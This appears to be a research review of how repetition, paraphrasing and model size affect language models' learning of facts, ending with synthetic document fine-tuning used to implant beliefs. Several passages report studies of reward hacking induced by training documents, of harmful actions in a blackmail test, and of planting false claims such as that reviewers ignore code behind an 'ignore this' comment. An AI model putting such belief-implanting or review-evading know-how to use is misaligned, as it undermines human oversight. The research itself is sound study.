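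Neither set of experiments compared model sizes on reversed statements. Treutlein and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the function task because of cost. The results show that general knowledge can sometimes replace training in the other direction, but they can't show whether a larger model needs fewer exposures in that direction.

### Two facts from separate documents

Two-hop questions, such as "When is the birthday of Anna's closest friend?", require two linked facts. They are difficult when a model has to answer without first writing down who the friend is.

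In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. They pretrained GPT-2 models of 124M, 354M and 774M parameters on five rewordings of each biography. At all three sizes, the models correctly answered 93% to 94% of questions about single facts, but only 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Karmim and colleagues also cite earlier work that found such a gap between single-fact and two-hop questions in models of up to 175B parameters.

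The kind of exposure made a much larger difference. For some of the people, the researchers added two-hop statements to the pretraining data that gave the answer without naming the person in between. They then fine-tuned the 124M model on questions about three quarters of these people and tested it on the rest. It correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about them, but never more than 2% about people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies. Two-hop statements that did name the person in between did not help by themselves. The added statements also took up 70% of the training mixture, leaving less room for the biographies. In one version, accuracy on single facts about the other people fell to 40%.

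In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with eight layers, or successive stages of processing, on artificial facts and some two-hop questions. Their experiment suggests why more exposures to the separate facts don't help. Given a two-hop question, the network's lower layers work out the entity in the middle, such as the friend, and its upper layers must then look up a fact about that entity.

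But when the network learns the second fact from a standalone statement, the lower layers learn to retrieve it, and the upper layers learn only to turn the result into an output. The layers that can retrieve the friend's birthday have therefore already run by the time the network identifies the friend. Longer training on the same data never fixed this. The network succeeded only when the second fact had been the second step of another two-hop question in training, which had taught the upper layers to use it.

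Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by sending the network's output through the same layers again, which made the knowledge stored in the lower layers available for the second step. They did not vary the network's size, but their explanation gives little reason to expect that a larger network of the same design would succeed from separate statements alone.

Results from larger models are consistent with this. The most direct test is in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), which describes fine-tuning experiments on models including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reports that the models failed to combine two newly taught facts, but could succeed when one fact was new and they knew the other from pretraining. This fits the food questions about City 50337, where the model had to learn which city it was but already knew what people eat in France. It also fits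 the rise with model size in Meinke and Evans's test with capitals, because the models knew from pretraining which country each capital belongs to.

Experiment 1c is a partial exception. GPT-3 answered in German after learning both the alias and the task from fine-tuning, though it had also seen demonstrations in which other chatbots went from alias to name to task. It succeeded on only one task, and the result depended heavily on the prompt.

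### Do the newest models still fail?

Recent models have become much better at combining facts learned in pretraining. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out reasoning steps (a chain of thought, or CoT). Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most likely answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

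| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more steps of internal computation before it answers. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on questions that required two facts. No model did much better than chance on questions that required four. The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning and had to count any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the Gemini scores.

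The results show progress across generations of these models, although Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. They can't show how much of that progress came from size, because the models also differ in training data and methods, and their developers don't publish their sizes.

Most of the remaining errors come from failing to combine facts the model already knows. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. When Greenblatt put the relevant facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, the model also answered every two-step and three-step question correctly. It can therefore recall the facts, and it can combine several facts given in the prompt, but it often fails when it has to do both at once.

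Smaller models struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), Allen-Zhu pretrained models of up to 8B parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining two of these statements. Only the 8B models of the standard transformer design reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model of this size that fails to combine two facts from training may be unable to take two steps at once, in which case more exposures to either fact would not be enough.

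The number of exposures may still matter for the largest models. On questions that Greenblatt chose to involve better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Well-known facts appear in more documents and in more connections with other facts. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that these connections could explain why facts from pretraining are easier to combine than facts from fine-tuning, but the results do not show whether ordinary text can replace their purpose-written two-hop statements.

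Models have also improved more slowly at reasoning without written steps than they have in general. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In an earlier study of software tasks, which allowed written reasoning, that length doubled every 182 days. Without written reasoning, it has taken about twice as long to double. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A current model may therefore act on a description mainly by writing out what it recalls and then following it, so it would need only enough exposures to recall the description.

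## Does rewording the text matter less as models grow?

Rewording probably doesn't matter less as models grow, at least up to 32B parameters. In the most direct comparison, paraphrases of a document helped models of 7B and above but slightly hurt a 1B model, and texts that explained the same material in other forms helped more as size increased. Large batches filled with ordinary text remove most of the advantage of simple paraphrases over copies. Because developers usually train large models with large batches, it can look as if model size makes rewording unnecessary.

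### Needing fewer rewordings and gaining less from them

A larger model may need fewer rewordings than a small one to reach a given score, but that doesn't mean it gains less from each one. The table shows invented accuracies for two models trained on each fact 100 times, in 1, 5 or 20 different wordings.

| Model (invented numbers) | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 50% |
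| Large | 20% | 50% | 85% |

The large model reaches 50% with 5 wordings, while the small one needs 20. But going from one wording to five adds 30 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. The number of wordings needed to reach a target helps in deciding how many to write, while the gain helps in deciding whether to pay for rewording at all.

The benefit of rewording can also appear to shrink as models grow because it is measured in percentage points. A model that already scores 90% after training on copies can gain at most 10 points from rewording. But a 9-point rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 11, the same factor as a 45-point rise from 10% to 55%.

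### Five biographies per person

Much of the advice to reword training text goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could reproduce the biographies of invented people but could not answer questions about them. The table shows how accuracy on those questions changed when a 124M model trained on more varied biographies. Each biography had six sentences, one for each fact.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
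|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. When the order was fixed, a person's employer always came after the same four facts, so the model could predict it from those facts instead of from the name. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the classifier could identify the employer almost every time once the name had appeared. The exception was the birth date,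 which always came straight after the name. The model trained on single biographies answered 33% of questions about it correctly.

The comparison in the table used only one model size, so it can't show whether the benefit of rewording changes with size. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger model, with 682M parameters, on copies of each biography without rewording. After 1,350 exposures to each biography, it still answered almost no questions correctly, and they report similar results at 1B in later work. In that size range, more parameters therefore did not make up for a lack of variety in the text.

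Later studies used far more than five rewordings. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* interprets the biography experiments as showing that five are enough, but its own models trained on 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) point out that Allen-Zhu and Li tested only fairly small models trained from scratch. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained an existing model on 200 paraphrases of each of 128 Japanese news articles. The first round raised accuracy on questions about the articles from 2% to 14%. Accuracy reached 82% only after they had also trained the model on questions and answers, over several rounds.

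### Paraphrases and explanations from 1B to 32B

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared copies, paraphrases and auxiliary views in four OLMo-2 models (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B). They taught the models 36 documents published after the models' training data was collected: 12 computer science papers, 12 US appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports. They searched the training data for each document's title and ten of its sentences and found no matches.

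The documents averaged about 5,900 tokens, so each contained many facts. GPT-4.1 paraphrased them one paragraph at a time, keeping technical terms and headings. GPT-5-mini wrote the auxiliary views, which were blog posts, textbook chapters and pages of questions and answers. For example, if a paper mentions that a term drops out of a formula, a paraphrase restates this in other words. On a question-and-answer page, a confused student might ask why the term drops out, and the reply would work through the steps.

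Each run lasted 100 updates. Every update included text about all the documents, and ordinary web text filled the rest of the batch. The models therefore had 100 exposures to the material in one of four forms:

- copies of the originals
- the originals and nine paraphrases of each, in rotation
- the originals, the paraphrases and auxiliary views
- auxiliary views alone

The researchers repeated text in the first two versions so that all versions had the same number of tokens about the documents. Adding auxiliary views therefore meant showing the model less of the original text.

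They tested the models on 6,435 statements that ended in a phrase from the original document, and on 430 that required combining facts to reach a conclusion the document did not state outright. They also turned many of these statements into multiple-choice questions.

The 1B model gained little from auxiliary views. The 7B model did better with them than with copies or paraphrases, and the advantage grew with size up to 32B. This pattern held even for facts stated outright in the original. Training on auxiliary views alone was an exception because it improved multiple-choice accuracy but led to lower probabilities for exact phrases from the original.

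Leaked answers probably don't explain the advantage, since the auxiliary views contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did. For directly stated facts, they included 33% of the phrases, compared with 70% in the originals. The advantage also didn't depend on using a strong model to write the texts. Lee and colleagues generated new auxiliary views with 11 other setups, using models from 12B to 744B, and trained the 7B model on each set. Its best accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts was always between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The 20B model that produced the most effective texts scored lowest when tested on its own knowledge of the subjects, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from extra knowledge added by the model writing the texts.

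Small models may gain less because they lack the background to follow an explanation. On multiple-choice questions about topics a reader needs to know to understand the documents, the 1B model scored 44% and the 7B model 69%. However, replacing some of the paraphrases with textbook chapters on those topics did not consistently improve the results.

In a separate experiment with six documents, the 7B model trained in batches of 64 sequences on either copies or the original and nine paraphrases. With copies, performance on the statements that required combining facts improved for about 20 exposures, leveled off, and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, it improved until about 40 exposures, when each of the ten wordings had appeared only about four times. Using ten wordings therefore roughly doubled the useful number of exposures rather than multiplying it by ten. Paraphrases helped only at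 7B and above, and were slightly harmful at 1B.

Lee and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every model size, which makes the comparison between sizes less certain. They think the shared rate understated the effect of size, because the 13B and 32B models had been pretrained at higher rates. In tests with the 7B model, the advantages of both paraphrases and auxiliary views grew as the rate increased. But the shared rate could also have overstated the effect, because an update at the same rate may change a larger model's output more. Larger models may then overfit copies sooner, which would make paraphrases look more useful.

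The experiments also included no model larger than 32B parameters and covered only three subject areas. They briefly continued training existing models, so the results might differ in a full pretraining run.

### Why large batches remove most of the benefit

In the experiment with six documents, the advantage of paraphrases depended on batch size. With batches of 256 sequences, copies gave almost the same results as paraphrases on statements that required combining facts. This was because copies improved, while paraphrases scored about the same at every batch size.

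Lee and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary text in each batch. Each update combines the changes that would lower the model's error on each text in the batch. If a few documents make up much of the batch, the model can lower its error by fitting their exact wording, and every further copy strengthens that fit. In a larger batch, the same documents are mixed with more ordinary text, which counteracts changes that help with only one exact passage and make other predictions worse. Paraphrases have a similar effect, because a change that helps with only one wording doesn't help with the next. Either a larger batch or paraphrases are therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and using both adds little.

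The results differed for directly stated facts. At small batch sizes, paraphrases helped models of 7B and above, perhaps because the test statements were also reworded. Increasing the batch size had almost no effect on how well models learned from copies, but it reduced the advantage of paraphrases. With 256 sequences per batch, the 7B and 13B models learned slightly better from copies. The researchers suggest that the ordinary text weakened what the models learned from the paraphrases.

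They also resumed the 7B model's original pretraining with its own data and learning-rate schedule, using batches of 1,024 sequences, and added the documents for 100 updates. In the table of results, "stated" means facts stated in the original and "combined" means conclusions drawn from several facts. Log probabilities are in nats, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Training text | Stated, log probability | Stated, multiple choice | Combined, log probability | Combined, multiple choice |
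|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Copies | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views alone | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

Auxiliary views still had a consistent advantage over copies here, but paraphrases did not. For conclusions drawn from several facts, copies and paraphrases raised multiple-choice accuracy by less than one percentage point, while auxiliary views alone raised it by almost ten points. If large batches help only by preventing overfitting to exact wording, they can't supply the connections between facts that a new explanation adds.

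Batch size may also explain why two studies seem to disagree. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found a large benefit from varied biographies, used batches of about 49,000 tokens (96 sequences of 512 tokens). Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million tokens and found that their 7B OLMo model gained more from each identical copy than from each paraphrase, even when they tested it on reworded sentences. But the gain from copies also faded slightly faster, and by the end of the run copies and paraphrases had led to similar improvements. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they describe this result as paraphrasing making learning worse.

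The explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. In the six-document experiment, copies were still helping after ten exposures, so the runs by Chang and colleagues may have ended too early, at ten exposures, for copies to do harm. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch for hundreds of passes on biographies alone, with no ordinary text to limit overfitting.

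If ordinary text protects the model, a large batch won't help when everything in it concerns the same few facts, as can happen in fine-tuning. A larger batch would then only put more copies into each update.

### Adding noise instead of paraphrases

Paraphrasing takes computing power because another model has to write all the new text. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) tried to vary repeated text with less computation. In each pass, they replaced a random 10% to 30% of the input tokens with a mask symbol or random tokens, but still trained the model to predict the original text. For a sentence that begins "Michael Chen continues to lead", the input might be "Michael [mask] continues to" and the correct prediction "lead". This can make the model rely less on an exact sequence of words.

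The researchers tested this on descriptions of 24 invented companies, about 85,000 tokens in total. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and asked it questions such as who founded one of the companies. The table shows its accuracy with and without masking. The last row refers to texts in which another model described how people, products and other things in the documents are related. These texts are closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases.

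| Training text | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| Paraphrases | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Descriptions of relationships | 36.1% | 53.1% |

Masking the originals worked as well as paraphrasing them. It took 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training on the originals, while paraphrasing took 9.9 times as much, including the computation used to write the paraphrases. The best results, however, came from combining masking with new text. Masking therefore provides part of the benefit of rewording, probably the part that comes from preventing overfitting, but it can't reorder the facts or connect them in new ways.

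Across four sets of documents, the best form of this noise raised Mistral-7B's average accuracy from 17.6% to 27.7%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B from 17.8% to 19.9%. Llama-2-7B, which is the same size as Mistral, gained only one point, from 13.9% to 14.9%. The gains differed more between the two 7B models than between Mistral and Qwen, so these results provide little evidence about whether the benefit depends on model size.

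*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) provides a somewhat better comparison, though with much smaller models. Models with 134M and 336M parameters were trained for 32 passes on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Both began to overfit after about five passes, and their prediction error on new text then rose by 2.83 nats in the smaller model and 2.73 in the larger one. Replacing some input tokens with random ones limited the rise to 1.58 and 2.04 nats, respectively. The smaller model benefited more, but the figures come from a single run of each model and measure general prediction, not recall of facts.

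### The case that rewording fades with size

The best argument that large models need less rewording is that they have already learned what rewording teaches. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, so the models had to learn from the biographies that a fact belongs to the person named at the start. A large pretrained model was trained on text about millions of people, places and products, many of them described in different ways. It may have learned to store any new fact under the relevant name, even if the fact appears in only one wording.

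Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's results support this. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also improved for those with only one. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although it had seen only one wording of each biography. Varied text about some facts can therefore teach a model how to store other facts.

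Larger models may be better at this kind of transfer, since Grosse and colleagues found that they are influenced more than smaller models by texts related in meaning to the prompt. Large batches may also reduce the need for paraphrases, because they prevent much of the same overfitting. A large model trained in large batches might therefore learn as well from a few copies of a text as from a few paraphrases.

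This is a good reason to expect little from simple paraphrases scattered through an ordinary pretraining run, but it is much weaker as a claim about model size. When Lee and colleagues compared models under the same conditions, paraphrases helped the 7B and larger models but not the 1B model, the opposite of what the argument implies. The advantage of auxiliary views also grew with size, even though all of their models had already been pretrained on ordinary text. Even the 175B version of GPT-3 failed to act on chatbot descriptions when it had trained only on copies of them.

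Very large models also remain sensitive to wording when they answer questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared models' accuracy in English and Spanish on a set of science questions. Using several paraphrases of each answer option reduced the gap between the languages from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points in a 72B model and from 4.0 to 2.7 in a 120B model, so part of the apparent gap in knowledge was an effect of phrasing. This shows that models of this size don't fully separate a fact from the words that express it, but it is only indirect evidence about training text because it concerns the wording of test questions.

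### Do copies wear out sooner in larger models?

If larger models fit exact text faster, further copies may become useless or harmful after fewer exposures. Varied wording could then matter more for larger models, even though they need fewer exposures in total.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, found this pattern in models of 137M to 3B parameters. They took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, turned each into a sentence using a fixed template, and inserted the sentences into 58 billion tokens of educational web text between 10 and 10,000 times each. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions such as what material a bottle is made of. Accuracy rose with the number of copies, peaked, and eventually fell below that of models that had seen no inserted facts. The researchers described the curve as

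accuracy = *a* × *F*^*b* × *e*^(−*cF*)

where *F* is the number of copies and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted for each model. The first part, *F*^*b*, represents the benefit of repetition, and the exponential represents the harm, which eventually outweighs it. The peak is at *F* = *b*/*c*, and it came at lower counts in larger models.

The larger models therefore needed fewer copies to reach their best score, but further copies began to lower their scores sooner. Lv and colleagues did not test reworded sentences, so they can't show whether variety would have prevented the decline. They also trained all their models with the same settings, which may have suited some sizes better than others. When the corpus contained more ordinary text, the best score came at a higher number of copies, which fits the idea that ordinary text limits overfitting.

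*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whole training sets. With a fixed amount of unique text, larger models should make fewer passes over it. If the amount of unique text grows with the model, the best number of passes hardly changes. Teaching a model a particular document is the first case, because the document doesn't grow with the model. Rewording the document is one way to provide more distinct text.

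*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) directly compared repeated and varied statements in Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B parameters. It used invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models were trained repeatedly on one statement of a fact in two formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

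The researchers graded each answer strictly and leniently. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that mentions only that Zorvathine melts in the cold passes the lenient test, but the strict test requires the conclusion that the container would melt. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact without using it. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. These ranges cover both model sizes, so the larger model showed no sign of needing variety less, although a twofold difference in size is a weak test. The models also trained on one example at a time with no ordinary text mixed in, and variety should help most under those conditions.

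Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the models' ability to use the fact. Rewordings and simple questions narrowed the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even without examples of the fact's consequences.

Training on repeated statements also made the model forget earlier facts. When the 4B model learned 20 facts one after another this way, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% when it learned from varied examples. The forgetting depended on how the later facts were taught. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples for the later ten raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points, whereas using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Even a model large enough to learn a fact from repeated statements might therefore forget other facts as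 it does so.

### Studies that vary both size and rewording

Measuring how the benefit of rewording changes with model size requires varying both, but most researchers have varied only one. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained 300M-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, along with up to 32 rewordings of each document. Prediction of ordinary web text improved with every increase in the number of rewordings but leveled off near 32, with about the gain they would expect from 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next worked better, equivalent to 1.80 times as much original text. They also report that the added text helped more capable models even more, though their main experiments used only one size.

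In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) varied both model size and the share of training text made up of rewrites. Each rewrite turned a web page into a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial, so most were closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases. With plentiful web text, the estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in a 22B model.

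This might suggest that larger models benefit more from rewriting, but the rise comes from the cost of writing the text. The researchers described a model's average prediction error as

error = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*(*R*)

where *N* is model size, *D* is the number of training tokens and *R* is the share of rewrites. The remaining symbols are fitted, and a further term applies when the natural text is repeated. Size and rewriting appear in separate terms, so the formula assumes that a given share of rewrites lowers the error by the same amount at every size. What changes is the relative cost. The 1.7B model that wrote the text would use more computation to rewrite 10% of a 100M model's training data than the 100M model would use to train on all of it. For the 22B model, rewriting 32% of the data adds less than 2% to the cost of training.

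The assumption of a constant benefit held up fairly well. The formula, fitted to much smaller models, predicted the error of the 22B models to within 1.4%. Rewriting still helped at that size, since using 32% rewrites instead of none lowered the error by about 7%. Some of this benefit came from new information, because the model that wrote the rewrites had trained on more code and mathematics than the web pages contained. The improvement was largest on code and absent on one standard collection of English web text.

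Another experiment removed most of this extra information. Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and used a model trained only on that text to rewrite it. This model was the same size as the one they wanted to train. Adding the rewrites gave better results than the best run on natural text alone at all four sizes tested, from 550M to 3B parameters. These results are about how well models predict text in general, which may improve without any particular fact becoming easier to recall.

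For individual facts, the chatbot experiments of Berglund and colleagues come closest to varying both model size and the amount of rewording. Their results resemble the table of invented numbers. The larger GPT-3 models needed fewer rewordings, but they also gained more from them when they had to act as the chatbot.

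## How much repetition and rewording do frontier models need?

No published experiment appears to show how many exposures or rewordings a current frontier model needs. Developers have reported amounts of text that worked, often tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, but they rarely looked for the smallest amount that would work. The few comparisons between capable models suggest that larger models learn implanted facts at least as well as smaller ones from the same number of documents, and that varied text still helps them.

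The largest model of known size in the main experiments on rewording is GPT-3, which dates from 2020. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model whose size Google has not published.

| Experiment | Largest model | Number of wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 682M | Varied from one to five, at 124M only |
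| Chang and colleagues | 7B | Fixed: ten copies or ten wordings |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8B | Fixed: one statement or 24 varied examples |
| Lee and colleagues | 32B | Fixed: copies or nine paraphrases |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70B | Varied, at a fixed total of 40,000 documents |
| Berglund and colleagues | 175B | Varied up to 300 |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Fixed: with or without added statements |

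Only Berglund and colleagues varied the number of rewordings in models of several sizes. The extrapolation that a 70B model might memorize a passage after two or three exposures concerns exact text, so it doesn't show how many rewordings a model of that size needs. Most of the evidence on more recent models comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses thousands of different documents about the same claim.

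### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Most recent work follows a procedure close to the one that Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, developed at Anthropic:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of documents that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
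3. The model writes several documents for each idea.
4. It critiques and revises each document.
5. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining, usually in a single pass.

To stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, Slocum and colleagues mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and start each synthetic document with a tag that the model sees but does not learn to predict. Apollo Research had the opposite problem. Its models could recall the implanted facts but often didn't use them. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes dropping the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. Apollo also got better results by writing documents about situations close to the ones in its tests.

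### The amounts researchers have used

Hu, Wright and colleagues used the method to change models' behavior (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They trained some models on documents about a Claude that often does this, and others on documents about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

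*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used documents to teach a model values. The documents present animal welfare as something competent institutions naturally consider, without telling the model to care about it.

| Work | Model trained | What the documents taught | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Llama 3.1 8B | Compassion for animals | 2,200 documents, at most 5.5M tokens |
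| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | One false fact | 40,000 documents, 20M tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and others | False facts | Usually 40,000 documents |
| Apollo Research | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Chosen facts | 9,600 documents, 20.5M tokens |
| Li and colleagues | 32B models | Principles behind intended behavior | 41M tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | Anthropic models of several sizes | That Claude never reward hacks, or often does | 92.3M or 149.9M tokens, three passes |
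| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Claude's constitution | Over 300M tokens |

### Why the amount used is not the amount needed

The reward-hacking experiment used far more text than it needed. The models processed about 277 million tokens of one set or 450 million of the other over three passes. But when Hu and colleagues tested versions saved during training, most of the change in reward hacking had come within the first 64 updates, or about 59 million tokens, which is less than one pass over either set. They call the large volume of text a key limitation and say they used it to make any effect easier to detect.

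The models may have needed fewer than 59 million tokens, because each update covered about 0.9 million tokens on the same subject. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 4,000 tokens of synthetic text per update, and their model typically began to side with a false claim after 1 to 5 million tokens, or about 250 to 1,250 updates. The reward-hacking models used at least 12 times as many tokens, but at most about a quarter as many updates. The two experiments taught different things, so neither comparison shows which was harder to learn, but together they show that a token count can't substitute for a count of exposures.

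Researchers also have little financial reason to look for the minimum number of documents. Writing 40,000 documents cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

The amount needed also depends on the quality of the text. Kutasov and colleagues compared two sets of example conversations for training Claude not to take harmful actions in tests such as the blackmail scenario. One set, with about 85 million tokens, showed an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. In the other, with only 3 million tokens, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Each set reduced the rate of harmful actions to about 1%. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution better, the rate was 19%. These were conversations rather than documents, but quality probably matters for documents too.

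Later training can also weaken what a model learned from documents. In the reward-hacking experiment, realistic training on conversations removed most of the more harmful behavior and left much weaker effects. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. A developer therefore needs enough exposures for the effect to last through the rest of training, which may be more than it takes to produce the effect.

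### More documents or more passes?

Slocum and colleagues trained their 70B model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. With 10,000, the model strongly favored the more plausible false claims when asked about them directly. Increasing the number beyond 10,000 further strengthened its belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It also improved performance on a stricter test that showed the model detailed descriptions of both the true and the false version. In every model that Wang and colleagues tried, more documents also strengthened belief.

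In these curves, a model trained once on more documents gets both more updates and more variety. To separate the two effects, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and repeated fewer documents more often. Using substantially fewer documents didn't weaken the model's belief in the more plausible claims, but it did weaken belief in blatantly false ones. One such claim was that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. When the model saw 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%.

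Apollo Research ran a similar comparison with a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens. In several of its experiments, three passes over a third of the documents led to better recall and more change in behavior than a single pass over all of them. The smaller set still had roughly 3,200 different documents, far more variety than most experiments on rewording have tested. For a plausible fact, a few thousand documents seem to provide enough variety, and repeats can supply further exposures. Neither comparison shows whether five or fifty documents would be enough.

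### What makes an implanted fact hold

Some documents teach a claim much better than others. To find out why, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the claim in places, supported it only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent or having them state the claim more directly substantially strengthened the model's belief in it. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

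The apparent authority of the source made no clear difference either. Belief was about as strong when the documents cited famous institutions as when they cited invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

A mistake by Wang and colleagues also shows how much consistency matters. They first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief, but later discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the invented world, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. A thousand exposures to contradictory documents may therefore have the effect of far fewer exposures to consistent ones.

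Wang and colleagues also compared a million tokens of these documents with a million tokens of rewordings of the description. The two worked about equally well when the model had to choose which of the two versions of the story was more likely to be true. This agrees with what Slocum and colleagues later found, that variety matters little for direct questions but a lot for indirect use of the claim.

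The model's prior knowledge matters too. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test. These probabilities explained close to 60% of the differences between claims on most tests of belief after training. Even a single model is therefore unlikely to need the same number of exposures for every fact.

### Results by model size

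Slocum and colleagues also implanted six false claims in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1B to 72B parameters. Larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. On open-ended questions, belief varied little with size, but most models already scored near the maximum. On two harder tests, where the model had to choose between the true and false versions, belief grew with size. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from small amounts of fine-tuning data.

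OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable family tested, showed the same upward trend. OpenAI's service did not allow training on plain documents, so these models were trained on conversations that supported the false claims.

Wang and colleagues tested three Claude models of increasing capability (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on blatantly false claims and found about the same level of belief in all three. They repeated the test on models that had the same design and training data and differed only in scale. Belief stayed flat or rose with scale on the tests that compared the true version of a claim with the false one.

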